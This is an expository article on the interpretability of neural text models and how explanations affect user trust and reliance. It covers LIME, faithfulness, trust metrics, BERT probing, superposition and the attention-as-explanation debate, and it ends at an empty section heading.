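# Interpretability of neural text models and its effect on user trust

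## Explanations, trust and reliance: what the words mean and how they are measured

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. It has drawn much attention for neural text models, the programs behind chatbots, machine translation and automatic content moderation, because nobody can tell from their internal numbers why they produced a given output. Researchers therefore add explanations, such as a few highlighted words or a short written justification, which users see as the reason for an output. Many researchers hope that explanations will make people trust the system, and the computer scientist Ehud Reiter made a similar argument in 2019. The explainability-trust hypothesis is the general claim that making a system explainable is a suitable way to raise people's trust in it.

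Experiments can settle whether people trust a text model more when they see an explanation for its answer. Whether they should trust it more depends on whether the explanation is accurate and how good the model is. Both questions also depend on what "explanation" and "trust" mean, and researchers' definitions vary widely.

### What a neural text model computes

A neural text model splits text into words or pieces of words, looks up a list of numbers for each piece, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the results to the next layer. The model turns the final results into a label or a next word. For a film review, the last layer might give a probability of 0.91 that the review is positive. For a chatbot, it gives a probability for every possible next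 piece of text.

A model's parameters are the multipliers in its layers. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, so they change with the input. The list of activations at one point in the model is the text's latent representation at that point.

A model's size is the obvious obstacle to understanding it. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) points out that a small linear regression has so few parameters that they can serve as the explanation, whereas deep neural networks have up to billions. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), most people could work through a linear model with 20 parameters, but few would suggest that anyone can hold a thousand in mind at once.

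### What users see as an explanation

User experiments mostly use four kinds of explanation. Highlights mark the words in the input that supposedly influenced the prediction most. In one example that Luo and colleagues reproduce, a system for rating beer reviews marks phrases about appearance in red, smell in blue and taste in green. A written rationale gives the reasons in a sentence or two, and Lipton notes that a separate model that had no part in the prediction can write it. Similar examples are the training texts whose activations are closest to those of the new text. The newest kind is the reasoning trace, the text that a language model writes before its final answer, which users often see in full or in summary.

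Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate step produces them for a finished model or answer. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (natural language processing), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) write that post-hoc methods are attractive because they often work on any model and cannot harm its performance. They also report the long-standing criticism that these methods can give false explanations, and that it may be unreasonable to expect an explanation from a model not designed to provide one.

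Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a typical post-hoc method for highlighting words, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME only needs to run the model again, without access to its parameters or activations. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a film review, "we never feel anything for these characters", which a model rates as negative with probability 0.95. LIME proceeds as follows.

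1. It makes many copies of the sentence and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, so that a copy with one word missing counts for more than a copy with five missing.
4. It fits a simple linear model to these results, with one weight per word and at most *K* words allowed a weight other than zero.

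Suppose the probability of "negative" drops to around 0.30 whenever "never" is missing and hardly moves when "characters" is missing. The linear model will then give "never" a large weight and "characters" almost none, and the user sees "never" highlighted. In symbols, let $f(z)$ be the model's output for a shortened copy $z$, let $z'$ be a row of ones and zeros recording which words remain, and let $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ be the linear model. LIME looks for the word weights $w$ that make

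$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, where $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness of the copy to the original text $x$.

The weakness is in the last step, because a linear model adds up the separate contributions of words, but in "not bad" the effect of each word depends on the other. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is strongly non-linear even near the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well the linear model fits and telling the user.

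Their best-known example shows that an explanation can be useful by lowering trust. They trained a (non-neural) classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure would have trusted this classifier, but its reliance on these words is a good reason not to.

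### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A model trained to imitate human justifications will tend to write plausible rationales, but that training does not make them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasons.

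Users cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. If they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so when they rate one, they rate its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg add that better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would never show how the model reached its answer.

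Tests of faithfulness therefore examine the model without involving people. One common test erases the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes, then erases the lowest-ranked words and checks whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task instead of looking for a perfect one. They also warn against assuming, without testing, that "inherently interpretable" designs give faithful explanations. The same caution seems right for reasoning traces, because writing the trace before the answer does not by itself show that the model based the answer on the reasons in the trace.

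### Trust and trustworthiness

Most researchers treat trust as an attitude. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022; XAI means explainable AI) takes its definition from John Lee and Katrina See, for whom trusting an automated system means expecting it to help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they ask people about it. The shortest scale described in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) has two questions, on whether the person trusts the system and whether they are prepared to rely on it. Longer scales present a series of statements. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), chatbot users rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with statements including that they were wary of the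 system, that it was deceptive, that it was dependable and that they could trust it.

The most widely used scale dates from 2000 and has 12 statements, seven favourable and five unfavourable. Its designers, Jian, Bisantz and Drury, treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. The ratings fitted two separate dimensions instead, so a person can be fairly trusting and fairly wary at once. A researcher who reverses the five unfavourable items and averages all twelve would see such a person as lukewarm. The problem is broad, since the same paper cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire.

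*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) raises a more basic objection, arguing that trust requires risk. On this view, if a wrong answer would not harm the user, or if the user already knows the answer, a question about trust does not measure trust. Taken strictly, this would disqualify many experiments in which paid volunteers judge film reviews. It seems fairer to say that ratings from such experiments measure confidence in the model and may not carry over to cases where the user has something to lose.

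Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A system is trustworthy if it works properly and people would be justified in believing so. Researchers assess this by testing the system, for instance by measuring its accuracy on new texts. Jacovi and colleagues tie trustworthiness to a "contract", a specific thing that the model must be able to do, such as give correct answers or treat two groups of people alike, so a model can be trustworthy under one contract but not another.

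Their account also offers a way to judge whether people *should* trust a model more after an explanation. They say trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by measuring people's trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, something else was producing it, such as an attractive interface. An explanation that looks equally convincing on a good model and a damaged one would fail this test, even if it raised trust ratings.

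### Reliance and acceptance

Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output in a given case. Acceptance is willingness to adopt a system and keep using it over time. The direct measure of acceptance is continued use, but this takes weeks or months to observe, so researchers often ask people what they intend to do instead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard and a chatbot for industrial decisions, reports "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to use the system for later tasks. Stated intentions are weaker evidence of acceptance than records of actual use.

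Trust and reliance often go together, but neither guarantees the other. A person short of time may follow a system they distrust, and a confident expert may overrule one they trust. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. They also show how loose use of the word "trust" makes the literature confusing. In a 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan defined trust as the share of machine predictions that people followed. In a study of a university admissions algorithm the same year, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a rating scale. Lai and Tan found that explanations increased "trust", while Cheng and colleagues found no effect. These results do not conflict, because the first study measured reliance and the second measured an attitude.

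The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the model's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement does not distinguish people who followed the model from people who thought the same anyway. Researchers can separate the two by having people answer first, then see the model's output, then answer again. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) defines the switch fraction as the share of initially disagreeing answers that people change to match the AI. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved toward the model's estimate as a fraction of the initial gap. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the model's 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the way.

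Researchers can use all three measures without knowing the correct answer, which is convenient but means the measures cannot show whether following the model was wise. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### One hundred choices

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A model advises a user on whether each of 100 reviews is genuine or fake, and it is right about 80 of them. Because there are only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer always ends up with the right one.

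| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 10 | 17 |
| Agreement with the model | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 3 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 80% | 81% |

Final accuracy is the number of right AI answers that users follow plus the number of wrong ones they reject, a formula that Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) set out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Accuracy is 70 + 10 = 80 without explanations and 78 + 3 = 81 with them. Agreement with the AI rises by 15 points and accuracy by 1.

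The one-point gain in accuracy overstates the benefit of the explanations. Without them, the user followed 87.5% of the model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, a gap of 37.5 points. With them, the user followed 97.5% and 85%, a gap of 12.5 points. The user became worse at telling good advice from bad, and accuracy rose only because the model is usually right and the user followed it more often. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that accuracy can improve solely because people follow more advice.

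The loss is clear when the user is compared with someone who chooses at random which answers to follow. Following 80 of the 100 answers at random would give 68 correct decisions on average, and following 95 would give 77. The user's own judgement therefore added 12 correct decisions before the explanations were shown and 4 afterwards. The mix of errors also changed. Without explanations, the user followed 10 wrong answers and rejected 10 right ones; with them, the user followed 17 wrong answers and rejected 2 right ones. If following a wrong answer does clearly more harm than rejecting a right one, the user was better off without the explanations.

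The result might still count as complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. The pair's 81% beats the model's 80%, so the result qualifies if the user would have scored below 81% unaided.

Agreement can also stay the same while accuracy varies. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two thirds of cases. The person's accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong answers and 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

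### Measuring appropriate reliance

Counting right and wrong advice separately, as in the table, gives rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. Two further measures use the person's first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the model's answer when they were wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong. A good explanation should raise both, while one that merely persuades will raise the first and lower the second.

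Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little consensus on how to measure it. Thirteen measured over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, eight agreement and eight the switch fraction. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered before seeing the advice. This design isolates the influence of the advice, but Schoeffer and colleagues avoid it because many real decisions include no independent first answer and because people may cling to a view once they have committed to it.

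All of these measures are hard to apply to chatbots. A chatbot may argue for both options, or recommend one with reservations, and a user may adopt an argument while rejecting its conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether that user relied on the model, which the older measures cannot determine. They propose other measures, such as how much of the model's wording remains in the user's final draft and whether the user reached their goal, which for advice may become clear only days or weeks later. Logs of real conversations are of limited help because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes, they record what users type next but mostly not what users believe or later decide.

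## Inspecting BERT: why a text model's internal numbers do not read as reasons

BERT is a text model that Google released in 2018. Researchers used it for much of the early work on looking inside such models. Google published the trained parameters, so anyone could run BERT and record every number it computed. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) still uses BERT for some of its experiments, partly because most earlier work of its type did. BERT is much smaller than today's chatbots and mostly labels text instead of writing it, but both are built from Transformer layers, so most of the difficulties below apply to chatbots too.

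### One review in twelve layers

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two versions of the model, one with 12 layers and 110 million parameters and one with 24 layers and 340 million. They trained both on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them. To build a sentiment classifier, a developer adds one small layer on top and trains the whole model a little further on labelled reviews.

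Suppose the smaller version of BERT receives nine words from a film review, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". It splits them into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 and adds a marker at each end. If the vocabulary contains every word whole, that makes 11 pieces. BERT looks up 768 numbers for each piece and adds numbers that encode its position.

Each layer then applies attention, followed by a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between pieces. For every piece, an attention head computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update "performances", the head compares that piece's query with the keys of all 11 pieces, turns the results into 11 weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the 11 values. Twelve heads do this in parallel with different parameters. The feed-forward step processes each piece separately.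 It expands the piece's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each of them, and compresses the result back to 768. After each step, the layer adds the step's input to its output and then rescales the sum using layer normalisation.

After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses only the 768 numbers at the start marker. It computes two weighted sums of them, one for "positive" and one for "negative", and converts the sums into probabilities.

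By then BERT has computed over half a million numbers for nine words. The lists that enter and leave the layers contain 109,824, the expanded lists in the feed-forward steps contain 405,504, and there are 17,424 attention weights. Anyone can print them all and calculate exactly how much each number used in the final step added to a label's score. For example, if the 300th number was 0.8 and its weight for "positive" was 0.05, it added 0.04 to that score. But this doesn't work as a reason for the label, because nobody knows what the 300th number stands for.

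### Meaning spread over many numbers

The 300th number may not stand for anything on its own. In a distributed representation, a property of the text corresponds to a pattern across many activations, and each activation belongs to many patterns. A model can work well this way, and some short algebra shows why.

Let $h$ be a list of activations and let the next step be linear, with weights $V$, so that its output is $Vh$. Take any invertible matrix $M$. Replace the activations by $Mh$ and the weights by $VM^{-1}$. The output is now

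$$(VM^{-1})(Mh) = Vh,$$

exactly as before, for every possible text, although every number in the list may have changed.

In an invented example, a model represents each review with two numbers, the first measuring praise and the second measuring talk about actors. One review gives $h = (3, 1)$, and the next step applies weights 2 and −1, so the output is 6 − 1 = 5. A second model stores the sum and difference of these quantities instead, so the same review gives (4, 2). With weights 0.5 and 1.5, its output is also 2 + 3 = 5. The two models agree on every review, but neither number in the second model measures praise. The praise score can still be recovered as half the sum of the two numbers, but someone who inspected them one at a time would miss it.

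Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a list of numbers has no "privileged basis", meaning that nothing sets the individual numbers apart from combinations of them. Researchers therefore look for particular combinations of all the numbers, called directions. For instance, in older models that assigned a list to each word, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gives a rough gender direction.

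The argument is weaker where a non-linear rule acts on each number separately. One common rule, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). In the sum-and-difference version, the same activations are (2, 4), which ReLU does not change, and converting them back gives (3, −1). The two models now give different results, so the choice of coordinates matters here, and training may align meaningful features with them. In BERT, this applies to the 3,072 numbers inside each feed-forward step. The 768 numbers that pass between layers are closer to the linear case, although layer normalisation depends on their average and spread, which rules out many choices of $M$.

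Even special coordinates often make no sense to a human reader. Elhage and colleagues, who call only these coordinates "neurons", report that neurons in large language models rarely seem to match clean features, and many respond to several unrelated things.

### More features than dimensions

One possible explanation is that a model has more to store than it has numbers to store it in. If every feature of a text needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a list of 768 numbers could hold at most 768 features. Superposition means storing more than that by letting the directions overlap. (What counts as a feature is itself unsettled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and do not commit to any of them.)

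Three features in two numbers are enough to show how it works. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with 120 degrees between neighbouring arrows:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0),\quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),\quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

If the features have strengths $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the model stores only the two numbers in $h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + x_3w_3$. To read a feature back, it multiplies the matching coordinates of $h$ and that feature's arrow, then adds the products. This calculation gives 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for an arrow with either of the others. The −0.5 is interference, and ReLU can remove some of it.

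| Strengths of the three features | Read back | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The model recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two features are equally strong, it recovers both at half strength. If one of the two is much weaker, that feature disappears. If all three features are equally active, they cancel out and the model stores nothing.

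Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is present in 5% of texts, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of texts, so errors are rare. If each is instead present in half of all texts, two or more coincide half the time. Features of language are often rare. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, most words do not refer to any given famous person.

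This trade-off makes the model harder to inspect. The first stored number responds to all three features. It is 1 when the first feature is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so you can't tell from a reading of −0.5 which of those two is present.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained networks on artificial data with five features of different importance, and gave each network only two numbers to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Linear networks never stored more features than they had dimensions, because they cannot filter out the interference.

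The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the length of the list, so BERT's 768 numbers could in principle hold a very large number of features. But these experiments used tiny networks and made-up data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Theoretical work continues on the same toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate state in which some features overlap while the network drops others, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) analyses the geometry of the overlaps. Superposition is a plausible explanation for why BERT's neurons are so hard to read, but these experiments do not show how much of it BERT contains. Researchers have since built tools that try to separate overlapping features in much larger models.

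### What a probe finds and what the model uses

If the information lies in patterns across many numbers, a researcher can train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to find the patterns. The probe receives the activations for a word and learns to predict something about the word, such as whether it is a noun, while the text model's parameters stay fixed.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed BERT layer by layer and found that parts of speech became predictable first, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, then which expressions refer to the same thing. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In a baseball report beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Once probes could identify it as what was "smoked" (beaten), the label changed to an organisation,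 which is right for a sports team.

A high probe score may reflect the probe more than the model, however, because a probe is itself a trained classifier and may simply learn the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this problem using ELMo, a recurrent model (one that reads text word by word) from the same year as BERT. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, so that "brilliant" might always count as a plural noun and "finch" always as a verb. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

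| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With 1,000 hidden units, on the first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With 10 hidden units, on the first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, on ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one on the real labels, but it also learns almost 93% of the nonsense labels, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. The first layer appears to represent parts of speech slightly better than the second when judged by accuracy, but worse when judged by selectivity. In the last row, the layers that combine words with their context had random, untrained parameters, yet the probe still reached 96.3%, because knowing the word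 is often enough to guess its part of speech.

Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different type of probe that scored 74.5% on random labels. That score would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring the effort needed to extract a property, including both the probe's size and the amount of data it needs, instead of accuracy alone.

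The basic idea behind control tasks is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, presents them as the baseline for judging a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted them to two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its probes predicted whether copying a set of activations from the model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying worked more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

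Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. In BERT's last step, for example, with two possible labels, the probability of "positive" depends on a single direction in the 768-dimensional space, given by the difference between the two labels' weights. Information in the other 767 dimensions at this step has no effect on the label, but a probe could still detect it, such as the fact that the review names two people.

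BERT may also encode grammatical information that it does not use in its predictions. Rogers and colleagues describe several probing studies that recovered sentence structure from BERT's activations, and an experiment in which shuffling the words or removing subjects and objects did not change BERT's predictions. They think it more likely that BERT does not need its grammatical information for such tasks than that the information is missing.

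To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the output changes. Rogers and colleagues cite a study that did this and found that BERT relies on parts of speech when it predicts hidden words. Removing a single direction from the activations may not be enough, because the same information may also be present in other directions. If the output stays the same, the model may have used one of those, so, as the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) puts it, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

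### One neuron, three meanings

A more direct approach than using a probe is to pick one activation and look at the texts that make it largest. If those texts have something in common, the activation may detect it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* on the 768 numbers at the start marker in BERT's final layer. They call these numbers neurons, using the word more loosely than Elhage and colleagues do.

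The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT followed a different, unrelated pattern in each of three text collections. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top ones asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they showed people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. The model was the same each time, and any one collection alone would have supported a confident description of the neuron.

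To find out how common such patterns were, annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top ones or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons (20 of 25), against 14% of the random sets (4 of 29). But annotators also found patterns for 82% (27 of 33) of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special. Across four text collections, each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns.

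Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to several causes. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of neighbours lies at the far end of the same direction for each collection. Unusual sentences add to the effect. Among the Quora questions, the 1% that lay furthest from the others supplied 48% of all top activations. People are also good at seeing patterns, and some annotators found nearly three times as many per direction as others did.

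Some directions in BERT's activations do seem to keep their meaning across all four text collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within any single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four collections at once for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce across four collections. Reading the top ten sentences from one collection is a poor way to find these consistent directions. An explanation such as "this neuron detects questions about songs" would be plausible without being faithful, and the sentences that support it would make it more convincing.

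### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seemed easier to interpret than a model's other internal numbers, because each weight belongs to a particular word. By 2019, it was common to highlight a word with a high weight, such as 0.6 on "brilliant", and tell the user that it was the main reason for the label. The best-known arguments about this practice concern recurrent models with a single attention layer, which are simpler than BERT.

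In such a model, an encoder reads the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers $h_t$ for each word. The attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the weights add up to 1. The model bases its prediction on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They trained models to classify film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital records, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

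For the first test, they ranked the words in each text by attention weight, by how much deleting each word changed the output, and by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's input. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the attention ranking agreed with the gradient ranking at 0.37 for IMDb film reviews, and with the deletion ranking at about 0.30. For posts about hockey and baseball, both figures were below 0.15. On most tasks, the gradient and deletion rankings agreed with each other considerably better than either did with the attention ranking.

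In the second test, the researchers kept the encoder's output fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times per text, which often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, within 0.01 for the classification tasks, and they often found some. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", which looks like a good reason for the score. The alternative weights emphasised "was", and the model gave the same score. There were exceptions, such as hospital records that indicated diabetes, where moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words strongly indicated the disease.

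The model's structure helps to explain this. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the final step, then

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t),$$

so the score is an average of one score per word. A recurrent encoder mixes information from the whole review into every $h_t$, which can make these scores similar. Suppose they all lie between 1.9 and 2.1. Then the average does too, and the probability of "positive" stays between 0.87 and 0.89 wherever the attention goes. The list at "was" may already contain the effect of "waste", so a weight on "was" says little about the word itself. If the encoder treated words separately, "brilliant" might score 4 and "and" 0, and moving all the attention from one to the other would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.5. Jain and Wallace's results fit this account. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that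 processes each word separately, agreement between attention and the gradient on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, although in a real model a trained component computes them. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, and many solutions are unsurprising. A second explanation also does not make the first one false, so attention might still provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

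Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own four tests, again on recurrent models. The first was to check whether a task needs attention at all. They retrained the models with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds more of the positive cases with fewer false alarms. On the two news tasks, the score fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks because attention weights that a model hardly needs can't reveal much about its reasons.

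Next they retrained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights were fairly stable for short film-review sentences but varied a great deal for hospital records of patients without diabetes. This makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those records.

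For the third test, they trained an adversary, a complete model, to imitate the original's predictions for all texts while keeping its attention as different as possible. This is harder than adjusting weights one text at a time, but they succeeded to a considerable degree. On IMDb, the adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, where the maximum possible difference is about 0.69. For the phrase about "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method had moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, whereas the adversary spread it over several.

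The last test uses attention weights to guide a much simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify important words, they should improve that model's performance.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
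| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original recurrent model's weights helped more than those the simple model learned itself, and the adversary's were much worse except on the anaemia task. Trained attention is therefore not arbitrary. But this test shows only that the weights pick out words useful for the task, not that the original model relied on those words. A list of words that people use in praise would probably help the simple model too, but it would not explain how the original model works.

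Jain and Wallace's main warning, that a word with a high attention weight may not be why the model gave its answer, still holds for recurrent models. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that whole models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, and they say this should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. But their reply refutes the broader claim in Jain and Wallace's title, that attention is not explanation. Attention carries information about which words matter, though how much depends on the task, and Jain and Wallace's search exaggerated how easily the weights can change. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that neither paper gives evidence against attention as a source of merely plausible explanations, which researchers would have to test on people.

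Later work has not settled the matter. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, with little theory. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists attempts to redesign attention so that it explains more. It also cites two other researchers who asked why anyone should worry whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure word importance already exist.

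In BERT the highlighted words are even harder to interpret. The smaller version has non-linear steps between its layers and 144 heads, each with its own table of weights. By the later layers, the list at "brilliant" also contains information from the other pieces, as in a recurrent model. Many heads put most of their weight on the start and end markers or on punctuation. According to Rogers and colleagues, fewer than half of the heads in versions of BERT trained for particular tasks showed a pattern that might have a linguistic meaning. One hypothesis is that a head puts its weight on a marker when it has nothing to contribute. If so, a high weight there would mean that the head does not matter for that text.

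Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend using attention to explain Transformer models. They argue that the formal case against it contains errors, and they give a method for isolating the part of the attention weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention. In their experiments, efficient attention had a causal role in tasks that depend on context. Most attention displays show the raw weights, which mix efficient attention with parts that don't affect the output.

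## Tracing computation inside a large language model

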